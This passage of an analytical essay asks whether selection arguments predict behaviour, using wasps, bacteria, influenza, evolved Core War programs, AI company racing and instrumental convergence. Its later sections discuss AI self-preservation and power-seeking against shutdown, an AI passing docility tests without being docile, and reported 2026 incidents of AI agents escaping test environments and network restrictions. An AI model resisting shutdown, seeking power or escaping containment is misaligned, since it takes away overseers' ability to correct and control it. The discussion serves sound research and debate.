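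The model's predictions are much less accurate for another parasitic wasp, *Sclerodermus harmandi*. *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids* reports that sons made up an average of only 3.2 per cent of the offspring in 110 groups. The model predicts that the share of sons should rise steeply with the number of mothers, but each mother had about 0.8 sons however many others were present. An obvious explanation is that the mothers were related, but the models then available predicted only a slightly stronger bias towards daughters among relatives. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co-foundress number and kinship*, have since worked out how mothers should adjust their sex ratios to both the number of other mothers and their kinship, and their predictions agree with recent findings in this family of wasps. Adding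 an assumption to a model in this way is legitimate if researchers can test the assumption separately, as they can here by finding out which mothers are sisters.

Despite such exceptions, Hamilton's reasoning has held up widely, and *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* describes evidence from organisms as different as fig wasps and malaria parasites. Wasps are particularly good subjects because a mother can control the sex of each egg by fertilising it to produce a daughter or leaving it unfertilised to produce a son. This gives selection plenty of variation to act on.

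### A mammal that lives like a termite

In the mid-1970s the biologist Richard Alexander wondered why no known vertebrate was eusocial, which means living in colonies where a few individuals breed and the rest help them, as termites do. He reasoned from termites that a eusocial vertebrate would need a nest that was safe, easy to enlarge and close to plentiful food. He described a hypothetical tropical rodent that lived in burrows under hard soil and ate large tubers. A zoologist who heard him lecture told him that this sounded like the naked mole-rat of East Africa. In 1981 Jennifer Jarvis, who had been studying the species, published evidence that each colony has a single breeding female.

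Winther's *Prediction in Selectionist Evolutionary Theory* (2009) lists this prediction among the successes that critics of evolutionary theory overlook. It was striking because Alexander described the animal's way of life without knowing that anyone had found it. But he predicted what a eusocial mammal would be like if there was one. Most burrowing rodents are not eusocial, and his reasoning didn't imply that they would be.

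### Drugs and influenza

Antibiotic resistance is a safer prediction, because doctors know the selection pressure and bacteria are numerous enough for useful mutations to keep arising. In some cases, even the order in which the mutations arise is fairly predictable. Daniel Weinreich and colleagues reported in 2006 that five mutations in one bacterial enzyme together increase resistance to an antibiotic by a factor of about 100,000. Five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but in 102 of these at least one step does not increase resistance, so selection would not favour that step. Many of the remaining 18 orders are very unlikely.

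It is much safer to predict that bacteria will become resistant to a new drug than to predict how they will do it, because they may destroy the drug, pump it out or change the part of the cell that it attacks.

Knowing how an organism develops can narrow the possibilities further. Leconte discusses the biologists David Stern and Virginie Orgogozo, who wanted to predict where in the genome evolution is likely to act. Many genes influence where bristles grow on a fruit fly's back, but one called *scute* combines their signals and decides whether a bristle forms. Stern and Orgogozo therefore expected important mutations to be concentrated in the DNA that controls genes like *scute*. They admitted that their reasoning about *scute* came after the evidence, although they hadn't based it on the fly's evolutionary history.

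Influenza forecasters face a harder task, since vaccine makers need to know months ahead which strains will be common. In 2014 Richard Neher, Colin Russell and Boris Shraiman used the shape of the virus's family tree to predict which lineage of H3N2 influenza would give rise to the next season's viruses. Their predictions were informative in 16 of 19 years and nearly as good as possible in about 30 per cent of cases. But in 2021 Pierre Barrat-Charlaix, Neher and others found that mutations that had been spreading in H3N2 did not, on average, keep spreading. Their chance of taking over was about equal to the share of viruses that already had them, as it would be if they gave no advantage.

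One likely reason is that a successful strain reduces its own advantage by leaving many people immune to it. This makes influenza another case of the moving target that worried Elster. Yet the general prediction that the virus will keep changing to escape people's immunity is very reliable. In *Towards evolutionary predictions*, Wortel, Agashe and colleagues (2022) classify forecasts by scope, time span and precision. Influenza forecasts become much less reliable as they become broader, longer-range or more precise. Better measurements might help, since Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues (2020) argue in *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* that poor data on selection are one reason biologists predict it badly.

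### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988, Richard Lenski began the best-known experiment on whether evolution repeats itself. He started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor and gave them all the same food. Each day the bacteria use up their glucose in about seven generations, then go without until they are transferred to fresh liquid. Winther reports that all 12 populations evolved larger cells and lost the ability to live on most other sugars. The underlying genetic changes were also very similar.

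Winther treats this as a risky prediction that came true, because selection should change similar populations in similar ways and chance should not. This is a fair test of selection against chance. But the theory predicted only that the populations would resemble one another. Someone who knew just that the flasks contained glucose could hardly have predicted that the cells would be larger.

The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use for growth when oxygen is present. Any cell that could use it would have had a second food source. By about 31,500 generations, only one of the 12 populations had evolved this ability, though all had lived under the same conditions.

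Lenski's team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could restart the successful population from different points in its past. If a single rare mutation had been enough, the ancestor should have been as likely to produce it as its descendants. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among nine trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Populations restarted from later samples evolved the ability to use citrate significantly more often. The team concluded in 2008 that some earlier change, in place by generation 20,000, had made the ability easier to evolve.

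In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich showed that the ability can evolve much faster. They selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate and obtained 46 independent mutants, some within 12 to 100 generations. So history mattered a great deal in Lenski's population, which received glucose every day, but much less when the bacteria depended mainly on citrate to survive. Knowing that a trait would be useful tells us little about whether it will evolve, unless we also know how strong the selection pressure is and how the population could acquire the trait.

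Paleontologists have disagreed about how far such results apply to life as a whole. Gould held that if we could replay the tape of life, it would come out differently. In *Evolution* (2010), Simon Conway Morris argues that evolution is remarkably predictable, because unrelated lineages so often arrive at similar solutions. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence* treats both chance and repetition as well established and asks when repetition occurs. Blount, Lenski and the biologist Jonathan Losos partly answered this in a 2018 review, which found that closely related lineages repeat one another surprisingly often, but are more likely to evolve differently the longer they have been separated. They also warned that it is hard to say how common convergence is, because people notice the striking examples and have no count of the lineages that could have converged and didn't.

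Convergence may also be superficial. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* notes that similar traits can arise through different genetic mechanisms, and that a lineage's history may limit which mechanisms are available to it.

### Programs that fight for memory

Computer experiments can replay evolution many times from different starting points. In Core War, a game from 1984, small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. A warrior wins by making the others crash and being the last one running. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors, and kept the versions that did best. At every moment of a battle, the warriors still running split a fixed number of points, so a warrior scored more the longer it ran and the fewer opponents were still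 running alongside it.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these opponents, 89 per cent could be beaten by at least one evolved warrior. But an average evolved warrior could beat or draw with only 28 per cent of them, because it had adapted to the one it was evolved to fight.

Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 independent series of rounds, each with a different starting warrior. In every round, the language model evolved a new warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds. They tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that had not been used to evolve them. Champions from later rounds beat or drew with more of these opponents, and the results of champions from different series became more similar, although their code did not.

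The convergence in results was weak, and was visible only when Kumar and colleagues combined many series. If the trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. "Behaviour" here meant only a warrior's scores against the 317 opponents. Two warriors could get similar scores with different tactics, and warriors that beat nearly every opponent are bound to have similar scores. The 96 series also used the same language model to suggest changes, which may have made them more alike than fully independent series would have been.

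Even so, the contrast between results and code is useful. Battles select programs by their results, so they can make those results more alike without making the code more alike. Training may similarly make AI models behave alike without giving them the same motives, since several motives can fit the same training equally well.

The experiment also suggests which tactics help a program last. The best warriors ran many processes at once, probably because an opponent had to stop every one of them. Among warriors with fewer processes, those that spread across more of the memory did better. Progress also depended on which opponents stayed in the contest. When each new warrior had to beat only the latest champion, Kumar and colleagues often found three warriors that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. When each new warrior had to face as many as ten earlier champions, there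 were 77 per cent fewer of these circles.

### What the successful predictions share

In the successful cases, the selection pressure was known and fairly steady. Doctors know which drug they are giving, and biologists can count the mother wasps in a fig. Influenza is harder to predict mainly because the virus's own spread changes the pressure on it. Successful prediction also needs ample variation of the right kind. Bacteria exposed to a drug usually have it, as do wasps that can choose the sex of each egg, but Lenski's ancestral bacteria had almost none that affected their use of citrate.

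The number of possible solutions limits how specific a prediction can be. A sex ratio is a single number, so a population has little room to solve the problem in an unexpected way. When there are many solutions, as with the snails' shells or the warriors' code, it is safer to predict what the trait will do than what form it will take. How long a solution takes to appear depends on how strong the pressure is. Growth on citrate took anywhere from a dozen generations to tens of thousands.

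The trait also has to be measurable without assuming the theory. Anyone can count sons or find the dose of a drug that kills a colony. Barash's bluebirds were less informative because interpreting an attack depended on the explanation it was supposed to support.

By these standards, the prediction that AIs will resist shutdown is quite risky. Researchers can measure resistance in tests, but operators can change the selection pressure within weeks, and Hempel's objection about alternatives applies because resistance is only one way to stay in use. There may also not be enough generations. A million agents running on the same weights don't count as a million generations, because no new inherited variation arises between them. The prediction that breeding will make AI docile is risky too, because an AI could pass a test for docility without being docile.

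## Does competition between companies fix how they behave?

Elster rejected most functional explanations in social science, but he allowed that competition between firms might provide a real feedback loop. Firms that keep losing money eventually run out, while profitable firms can grow. If this pressure is strong enough, someone who knows what is profitable can predict how companies will behave without knowing anything about the people who run them. This reasoning underlies the common prediction that AI companies which slow down for safety will lose to companies that don't, leaving only reckless ones.

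### Profit as a test of survival

In the 1940s economists were arguing over whether firms maximise their profits, given that nobody can foresee the results of most business decisions. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that economists could make predictions without settling what managers think or want. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses do not, and a firm can profit through luck as well as skill. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling once the others have run out of fuel. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the remaining travellers would be found there instead, even though nobody had changed course.

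Such predictions are about firms as a group. When wages rise, for example, every employer might honestly say in a survey that the firm hasn't adjusted its workforce. But firms that already use less labour per machine have a cost advantage. If they survive and grow more than the others, average labour per machine will fall even though no firm has changed how much it uses.

Alchian argued that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so the behaviour that survives may be far from the best possible. How common a behaviour becomes also depends on how often firms try it in the first place. Long survival doesn't prove merit either, because it can come from luck alone. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten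 years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, drew the bolder conclusion that economists may assume firms act as if they were maximising profit. He argued that a firm guided by habit, chance or anything else will prosper and expand if it happens to do what a well-informed profit maximiser would do. Otherwise it will lose resources and can continue only if somebody supplies more from outside. He thought asking businessmen how they made decisions, as some critics did, was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they had lived so long. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) stresses that Alchian never made the "as if" claim. The difference matters for prediction because Alchian's argument shows only which of the behaviours firms have tried will do better.

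Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that some market regularities can arise even if nobody makes sensible decisions and no firm fails. Suppose many shoppers each have £100 to divide at random between bread and fruit, which both cost £1 a unit. On average, they buy 50 units of each. The price of bread then doubles, and each shopper receives another £50, just enough to keep buying the earlier average. If they still divide their money at random, they spend an average of £75 on bread and get 37.5 units. They buy less bread because of what they can now afford. Becker argued that limited budgets would lead even irrational firms to use less of anything that became more expensive. Such predictions are safe because they require few assumptions, but they don't cover whether a company will be careful with a dangerous technology.

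### Winter's objections

The economist Sidney Winter spent much of the 1960s and 1970s working out what would have to be true for Friedman's conclusion to follow. One requirement is that firms keep behaving the same way long enough for competition to have an effect. If a firm sets its prices at random every morning, last year's profits can't make good pricing more common this year, because nothing carries it over. Richard Nelson and Winter's 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* attributes this persistence to routines, a firm's settled ways of setting prices, hiring people or choosing what to research. Routines do for firms roughly what genes do for organisms, although firms also look for new routines when profits are disappointing, often by copying a competitor.

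For competition to spread effective routines, profitable firms must also expand. If the owners of the best-run firm in an industry prefer to keep it small and spend the profits, its routines will remain rare however well they work.

New firms can undo the effects of selection too. In an invented industry, a fifth of the firms with wasteful routines and a twentieth of the others close each year, and new firms replace them all. If half of the new firms are wasteful, the wasteful share settles at 20 per cent, even though wasteful firms are four times as likely to close.

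Winter had another objection, which applies even where selection has eliminated the unprofitable firms. Two firms may charge the same profitable price, one because it has calculated the price and the other out of habit. Selection favours both equally until conditions change. If the government introduces a new tax, the firm that calculates may adjust its price and the other may not. So an economist who knows that surviving firms have behaved like profit maximisers doesn't know how they will respond to something new, which is usually what the economist wants to predict.

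### When money flows to people who are right

Economists have analysed one form of market selection mathematically, asking whether traders with accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Ann knows this, but Bob thinks the coin is fair. They start with £100 each and bet everything they have in every round, dividing their money between heads and tails according to their beliefs. In the first round, Ann puts £60 on heads and £40 on tails, and Bob puts £50 on each. They share the £200 pot in proportion to their stakes on the winning side. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets 60/110 of the pot, or £109, and Bob gets £91. If it lands tails, Ann gets £89 and Bob gets £111.

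Each head multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's by 60/50, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 40/50, or 0.8. In 100 rounds with 60 heads, the ratio becomes 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, which is about 7.5. Ann then has £176 of the £200. But if Ann also spends 4 per cent of her money in every round before betting, and Bob spends only 1 per cent, the result reverses:

| Rounds, with 60 per cent heads | Ann's share if neither spends anything | Ann's share if she spends 4% a round and Bob 1% |
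|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 88% | 26% |
| 250 | 99% | 7% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 0.5% |

Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006, proved much more general versions of this result. They assumed complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible future event, and an economy whose total resources stay within fixed limits. If the traders are equally patient, the share of wealth held by those with less accurate beliefs shrinks towards zero, whatever their attitude to risk. If their patience differs, only traders with the highest value of log β − D survive in the long run, where β is the weight a trader gives to the next period compared with this one, and D measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. In the example, D is 0 for Ann and 0.020 for Bob, and β in the last column is 0.96 for Ann and 0.99 for Bob, so Bob's value of log β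 − D is higher.

The theorem also allows someone with inaccurate beliefs to win if their rivals' beliefs are less accurate. Without Ann, Bob would drive out someone who thought the chance of heads was 80 per cent, although both of them are wrong. Small errors can also last a long time. If Bob believed the chance was 58 per cent, Ann would need about 2,400 rounds instead of 100 to become 7.5 times as rich as him.

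The result can fail when markets are incomplete. If nobody offers bets on the coin, Ann can't profit from knowing more about it. Blume and Easley gave examples in which a trader with false beliefs displaces one with true beliefs. The false beliefs can lead the first trader to save more, perhaps out of fear of a poor future, and the better-informed trader has no way to bet against the mistake.

Competition can't be relied on to reward companies that judge the danger of AI accurately, because the market for beliefs about AI risk is very incomplete. A company that correctly foresees a catastrophe has no good way to profit from that belief beforehand, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay it. This is one of the better reasons to worry that reckless companies will prosper.

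### How strong is selection in real industries?

Large differences between firms persist even though selection seems severe, with about half of new American businesses closing within five years. Chad Syverson found that within a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity ranking produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen studied 732 medium-sized manufacturers in four rich countries and found that bad management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that had passed to the eldest son.

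Selection may also favour something other than what an observer expects. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied American plants that made simple products such as concrete, bread, ice and cardboard boxes, for which official records included physical quantities as well as revenue. Most earlier research had only revenue, so a plant could look productive merely because it charged high prices. When the team separated prices from physical output, they found that survival depended on profitability, and that differences in demand mattered more than differences in physical productivity. An efficient plant with too few customers nearby could close while a less efficient one with loyal customers stayed open.

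An AI company with a slower or more expensive way of training models than its competitors won't necessarily fail. Its customers may trust it more, or find it troublesome to switch.

### Do corporations evolve?

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used the Price equation to argue that corporations don't evolve in the way organisms do. Corporations compete for limited resources and some fail, but their offshoots don't resemble them closely enough for selection to accumulate over many generations. Much of a company's character comes from its leading people, and a chief executive can't be copied. If resemblance fades after four generations, selection can't accumulate for longer than that. DNA, by comparison, is copied with about one error per hundred million letters, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage has time to spread over 768 generations, and another advantageous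 gene can then build on it.

Yudkowsky compared the failure of badly run companies to the death of stars. We are more likely to see stars that burn for a long time, but their long lives don't make future stars burn longer. He also gave a rough measure of selection, which contributes one bit of information each time it halves the set of candidates. If only one company in a thousand survives, selection contributes about ten bits, while a complicated feature of a company may take hundreds of bits to specify. Almost all of that information must have come from the people who designed the feature.

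In the comments, readers raised two good objections. The first was that a company's successful idea can spread when other companies copy it, without anything like biological reproduction. Alchian had already treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and added that firms sometimes innovate by copying imperfectly. Another commenter doubted how well this works, because few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after decades of advocacy. The second objection was that a single round of selection can have dramatic results if it acts on something simple. For example, if self-copying machines had a built-in stopping mechanism, one whose copies lacked it could overrun everything without evolving any new complexity.

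The second objection is the stronger one for AI companies. Yudkowsky's argument makes it unlikely that market competition alone would produce an elaborate corporate strategy. But declining to pause is simple, and some companies may already be disposed to do it. If so, competition would need to remove the cautious companies only once to leave the ones that won't pause.

### Must AI companies race?

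The racing claim therefore depends on what happens to companies that slow down. Two leading developers provided some evidence on this in the second half of 2026.

*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (The Next Web) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in the summer, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training, with tighter security and no internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026)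 reports that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". In November OpenAI's rival Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Both companies were still among the leaders in early December, but these delays were short and don't show that a company could safely stop for a year. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two six-week delays would use up almost all of a three-month lead if no competitor slowed down as well.

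However, a company can lose its lead and still be far from going out of business, and the leading developers have a good deal of slack. Friedman's exception for firms that receive outside resources applies to much of this industry, since investors have paid for years of development and Google and Meta can draw on their advertising income. OpenAI also had more demand than it could serve. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because it was short of computing power. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other businesses kept running as usual during the September pause, as 北京商报 also reported.

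Safety measures can also impose lasting costs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. That is a real handicap, but it is much smaller than the productivity gaps that Syverson found between plants in the same industry. The comparison isn't exact, because AI customers can perhaps switch suppliers more easily than buyers of concrete can.

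Selection also has few companies to act on, perhaps a dozen close enough to the frontier to matter, counting the Chinese developers. Some drop out, as Inflection AI did in 2024 when Microsoft hired most of its staff, but safety pauses had little to do with that. With so few companies and exits, luck could easily matter more than any difference in caution. A company's caution also may not last long enough for selection to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI slowing down in August while Anthropic said it didn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. By November, Anthropic was delaying a training run.

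The racing claim is more plausible if the first company to develop sufficiently powerful AI could shut out all the others. Such an AI might speed up the building of its own successors so much that nobody could catch up. A single contest would then decide the outcome, and the survival of cautious companies until now would be weak evidence about it. But the winner needn't be the most reckless company, because a head start, more computing power or luck might outweigh a few weeks lost to caution. A company could also lose time through the kind of accident that caution prevents. So expecting such a contest justifies saying that delay lowers a company's chance of winning, but not that the winner will be a company that never delayed.

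### Imitation can spread caution too

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that commercial competition can lower companies' standards, but describes a "Race to the Top" that works against this. Anthropic asks people who join because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This account does include a feedback step: a practice attracts skilled people, competitors notice that they are losing recruits, and they copy the practice.

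It is also an account by the head of a company that benefits from being thought responsible, and it doesn't count the practices that competitors ignored. The events of 2026 don't settle the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, but both had recently had AI agents escape from test environments, so each might have acted for its own reasons, which is another example of Elster's third variable.

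Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for its caution. Its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to *AI*, a newsletter that relays figures from Reuters (Parekh, 2026). This is only slight evidence against the claim that markets force companies to race, because many things can move a share price on a given morning.

### Racing because others might

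Companies may race even if competition never eliminates any of them, because their managers may expect to lose if they don't. Racing would then spread through decisions inside existing companies rather than through reckless companies replacing cautious ones. Cohen would have called this explanation a purposive elaboration.

A simple game shows how this could happen. Two companies each get a benefit of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 2.5. Slowing down is the better choice for a company only if the chance that the other will do the same is above 80 per cent. If each company puts that chance at 70 per cent, both will race, and both will be worse off than if they had trusted each other and slowed down. Neither company has failed, and a more accurate belief about the other's intentions might have changed the result. If racing alone were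 worth 4 instead of 2.5, trust would no longer help, because each company would do better by racing whatever the other did, and they would need a rule that bound them both.

Company leaders' statements in 2026 fit anticipation much better than elimination. In September OpenAI publicly asked others to help slow the AI race (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Siddiqui reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with competitors. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that shared standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). The report adds that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Such statements may be partly for show, but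 a pause by a company that fears falling behind is evidence that competition leaves its managers some choice.

It is less clear how much choice companies have. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh notes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company's promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. We would expect this gap between what Anthropic wants everyone to do and what it will do alone if fear of competitors limits caution without ruling it out.

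Law could change this quickly if racing comes mainly from anticipation. A waiting period that applied to every company would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting, and managers could respond as soon as they believed their competitors would obey. If racing came from elimination, the same law would still remove most of the disadvantage, but the cautious companies would already be gone. The remaining companies would have to learn caution, or new, cautious companies would have to enter the market. The difficulty is getting every company to take part. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that it will be hard to get all the frontier developers to agree on how to slow down together, and an American law would not bind the Chinese companies, which Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months behind.

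## Does usefulness for almost any goal make a trait likely?

Under the instrumental convergence thesis, an AI might avoid shutdown because it foresees that shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal, just as a manager may race for fear of losing. People often confuse this thesis with survival arguments because both predict AIs that keep themselves running, but it has different premises and can fail for different reasons.

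### The chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes protecting themselves and acquiring resources as tendencies that advanced AIs will have "unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) condenses the reasoning into the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it should try to stay on. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short conference talk, the robot also breaks into other machines to copy itself, and steals resources.

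The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He begins with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island. We therefore can't infer much about an AI's goals from its intelligence. But Bostrom thinks we can still predict some of its behaviour, because a few means serve nearly every goal. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

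Applied to shutdown, the argument in full is:

1. The AI has a goal that it could still advance in the future.
2. Staying in operation would make the AI more likely to achieve that goal.
3. The AI recognises this.
4. The AI has some way to avoid shutdown.
5. Judged by everything the AI cares about, avoiding shutdown is better than its other options.
6. The AI acts on that judgement.
7. So the AI avoids shutdown.

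Omohundro and Bostrom mostly defend the premise that staying in operation would help with a very wide range of goals. The other premises have to be true of the particular AI.

This argument needs no population, copies or earlier failures. Even the first AI of its kind could reason this way, so the objections about heredity and the number of generations don't apply. In Cohen's terms, it is another purposive elaboration. But it assumes much more about the individual. Bacteria can become resistant to a drug without wanting or knowing anything, whereas an AI that has no goals, or doesn't realise that a shutdown is coming, has no reason of this kind to do anything about it.

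Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", observing that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns even though doing so serves almost everyone's goals. Similarly, an AI that protects itself only as a means to its goal should stop when protection no longer serves that goal. Bostrom adds that a particular copy of a program may matter little to its goal if another copy can carry on the work. Instrumental reasoning could therefore lead an AI to accept the shutdown of one copy but resist retraining that would change its goal.

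### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Bostrom argues that because certain means would help with most goals, many intelligent agents will pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, denies that this follows. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about robbing a bank, since money would serve many of his goals but he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

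Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that a wide range of AIs would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also grant that AIs might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, much as a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors.

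Some people reply that a superintelligent AI would give up so little by taking power that it would take it anyway. Gallow answers that what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants, so anyone who says the AI would lose little is assuming something about its desires. That assumption is hard to reconcile with their starting claim that an AI could want anything. But Bostrom's examples do support the reply for one sort of agent. Even an AI that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had really made 32, as long as it had no better use for them. The conclusion that an AI would take power is plausible if the AI cares about only one thing, and becomes less plausible with each other thing it cares about and would have to sacrifice.

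Gallow also tests the thesis mathematically. He assigns a random value to every way the world could turn out, puts an imaginary agent in a decision, and checks which choices it is more likely to make than it would be by chance. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. For example, an agent that wants only to bring someone milk as soon as possible would waste time by stopping to collect resources.

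The preference for later choices is easy to see. Suppose one action leads to a single fixed outcome, while another lets the agent choose between two outcomes afterwards. If the three outcomes have random values, the fixed one is the best only a third of the time. Staying in operation often keeps choices open, so this bias can favour survival in particular cases, but Gallow insists that the two are different. (Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

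Random desires are a fair test of a thesis that is supposed to hold for almost any goal, but they are a poor guide to the AIs that companies build. Developers train agents to finish long tasks, which gives staying in operation more value than it would have for a random goal. They also train agents to follow instructions, which may include an instruction to stop. How likely an AI is to avoid shutdown depends on how these influences combine, which can't be inferred from the range of possible goals.

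Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, the assumption that gathering extreme amounts of resources "promotes" almost any goal. Sharadin considers two philosophical accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports the assumption. One difficulty with the probability account is that whether an action makes a goal more likely depends on the alternative it is compared with. Seizing a data centre may make an AI more likely to prove a theorem than doing nothing would, but not more likely than asking its operator for more computing time would. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can avoid defining promotion by comparing the AI's actual options directly. But they then need to know what those options are and how the AI evaluates them, which is the information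 that instrumental convergence was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.

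In a simple example, an agent can shut down or enter one of three rooms, and it must stay wherever it goes. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will choose the state with a reward of 4. That state is shutdown in six of the assignments and a room in the other 18, so avoiding shutdown is best in three-quarters of them, even though none rewards survival itself.

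The theorem extends this reasoning to much more complicated environments. Suppose an agent could end up in either of two regions, and the larger region contains a copy of the smaller one with different labels on the states. Then, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to the states favour the larger region as favour the smaller. In a small example, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the guaranteed share of assignments that favour avoiding shutdown from half to three-quarters. The guaranteed share may be far higher in a game such as Pac-Man, where death leads to one final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities.

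Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward it gets for being in s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the one before. E is the average over possible sets of rewards, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in shutdown has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

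The mathematics is sound, but its assumptions do not describe present AI well. It assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually hide information and that trained policies are rarely optimal. A later result by Turner and Tadepalli requires only a decision process that someone can redirect towards different targets by changing a parameter, such as its goal. Reward also plays a different role in the theorem, where it defines what the agent is trying to get, than in training, where it changes the weights. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

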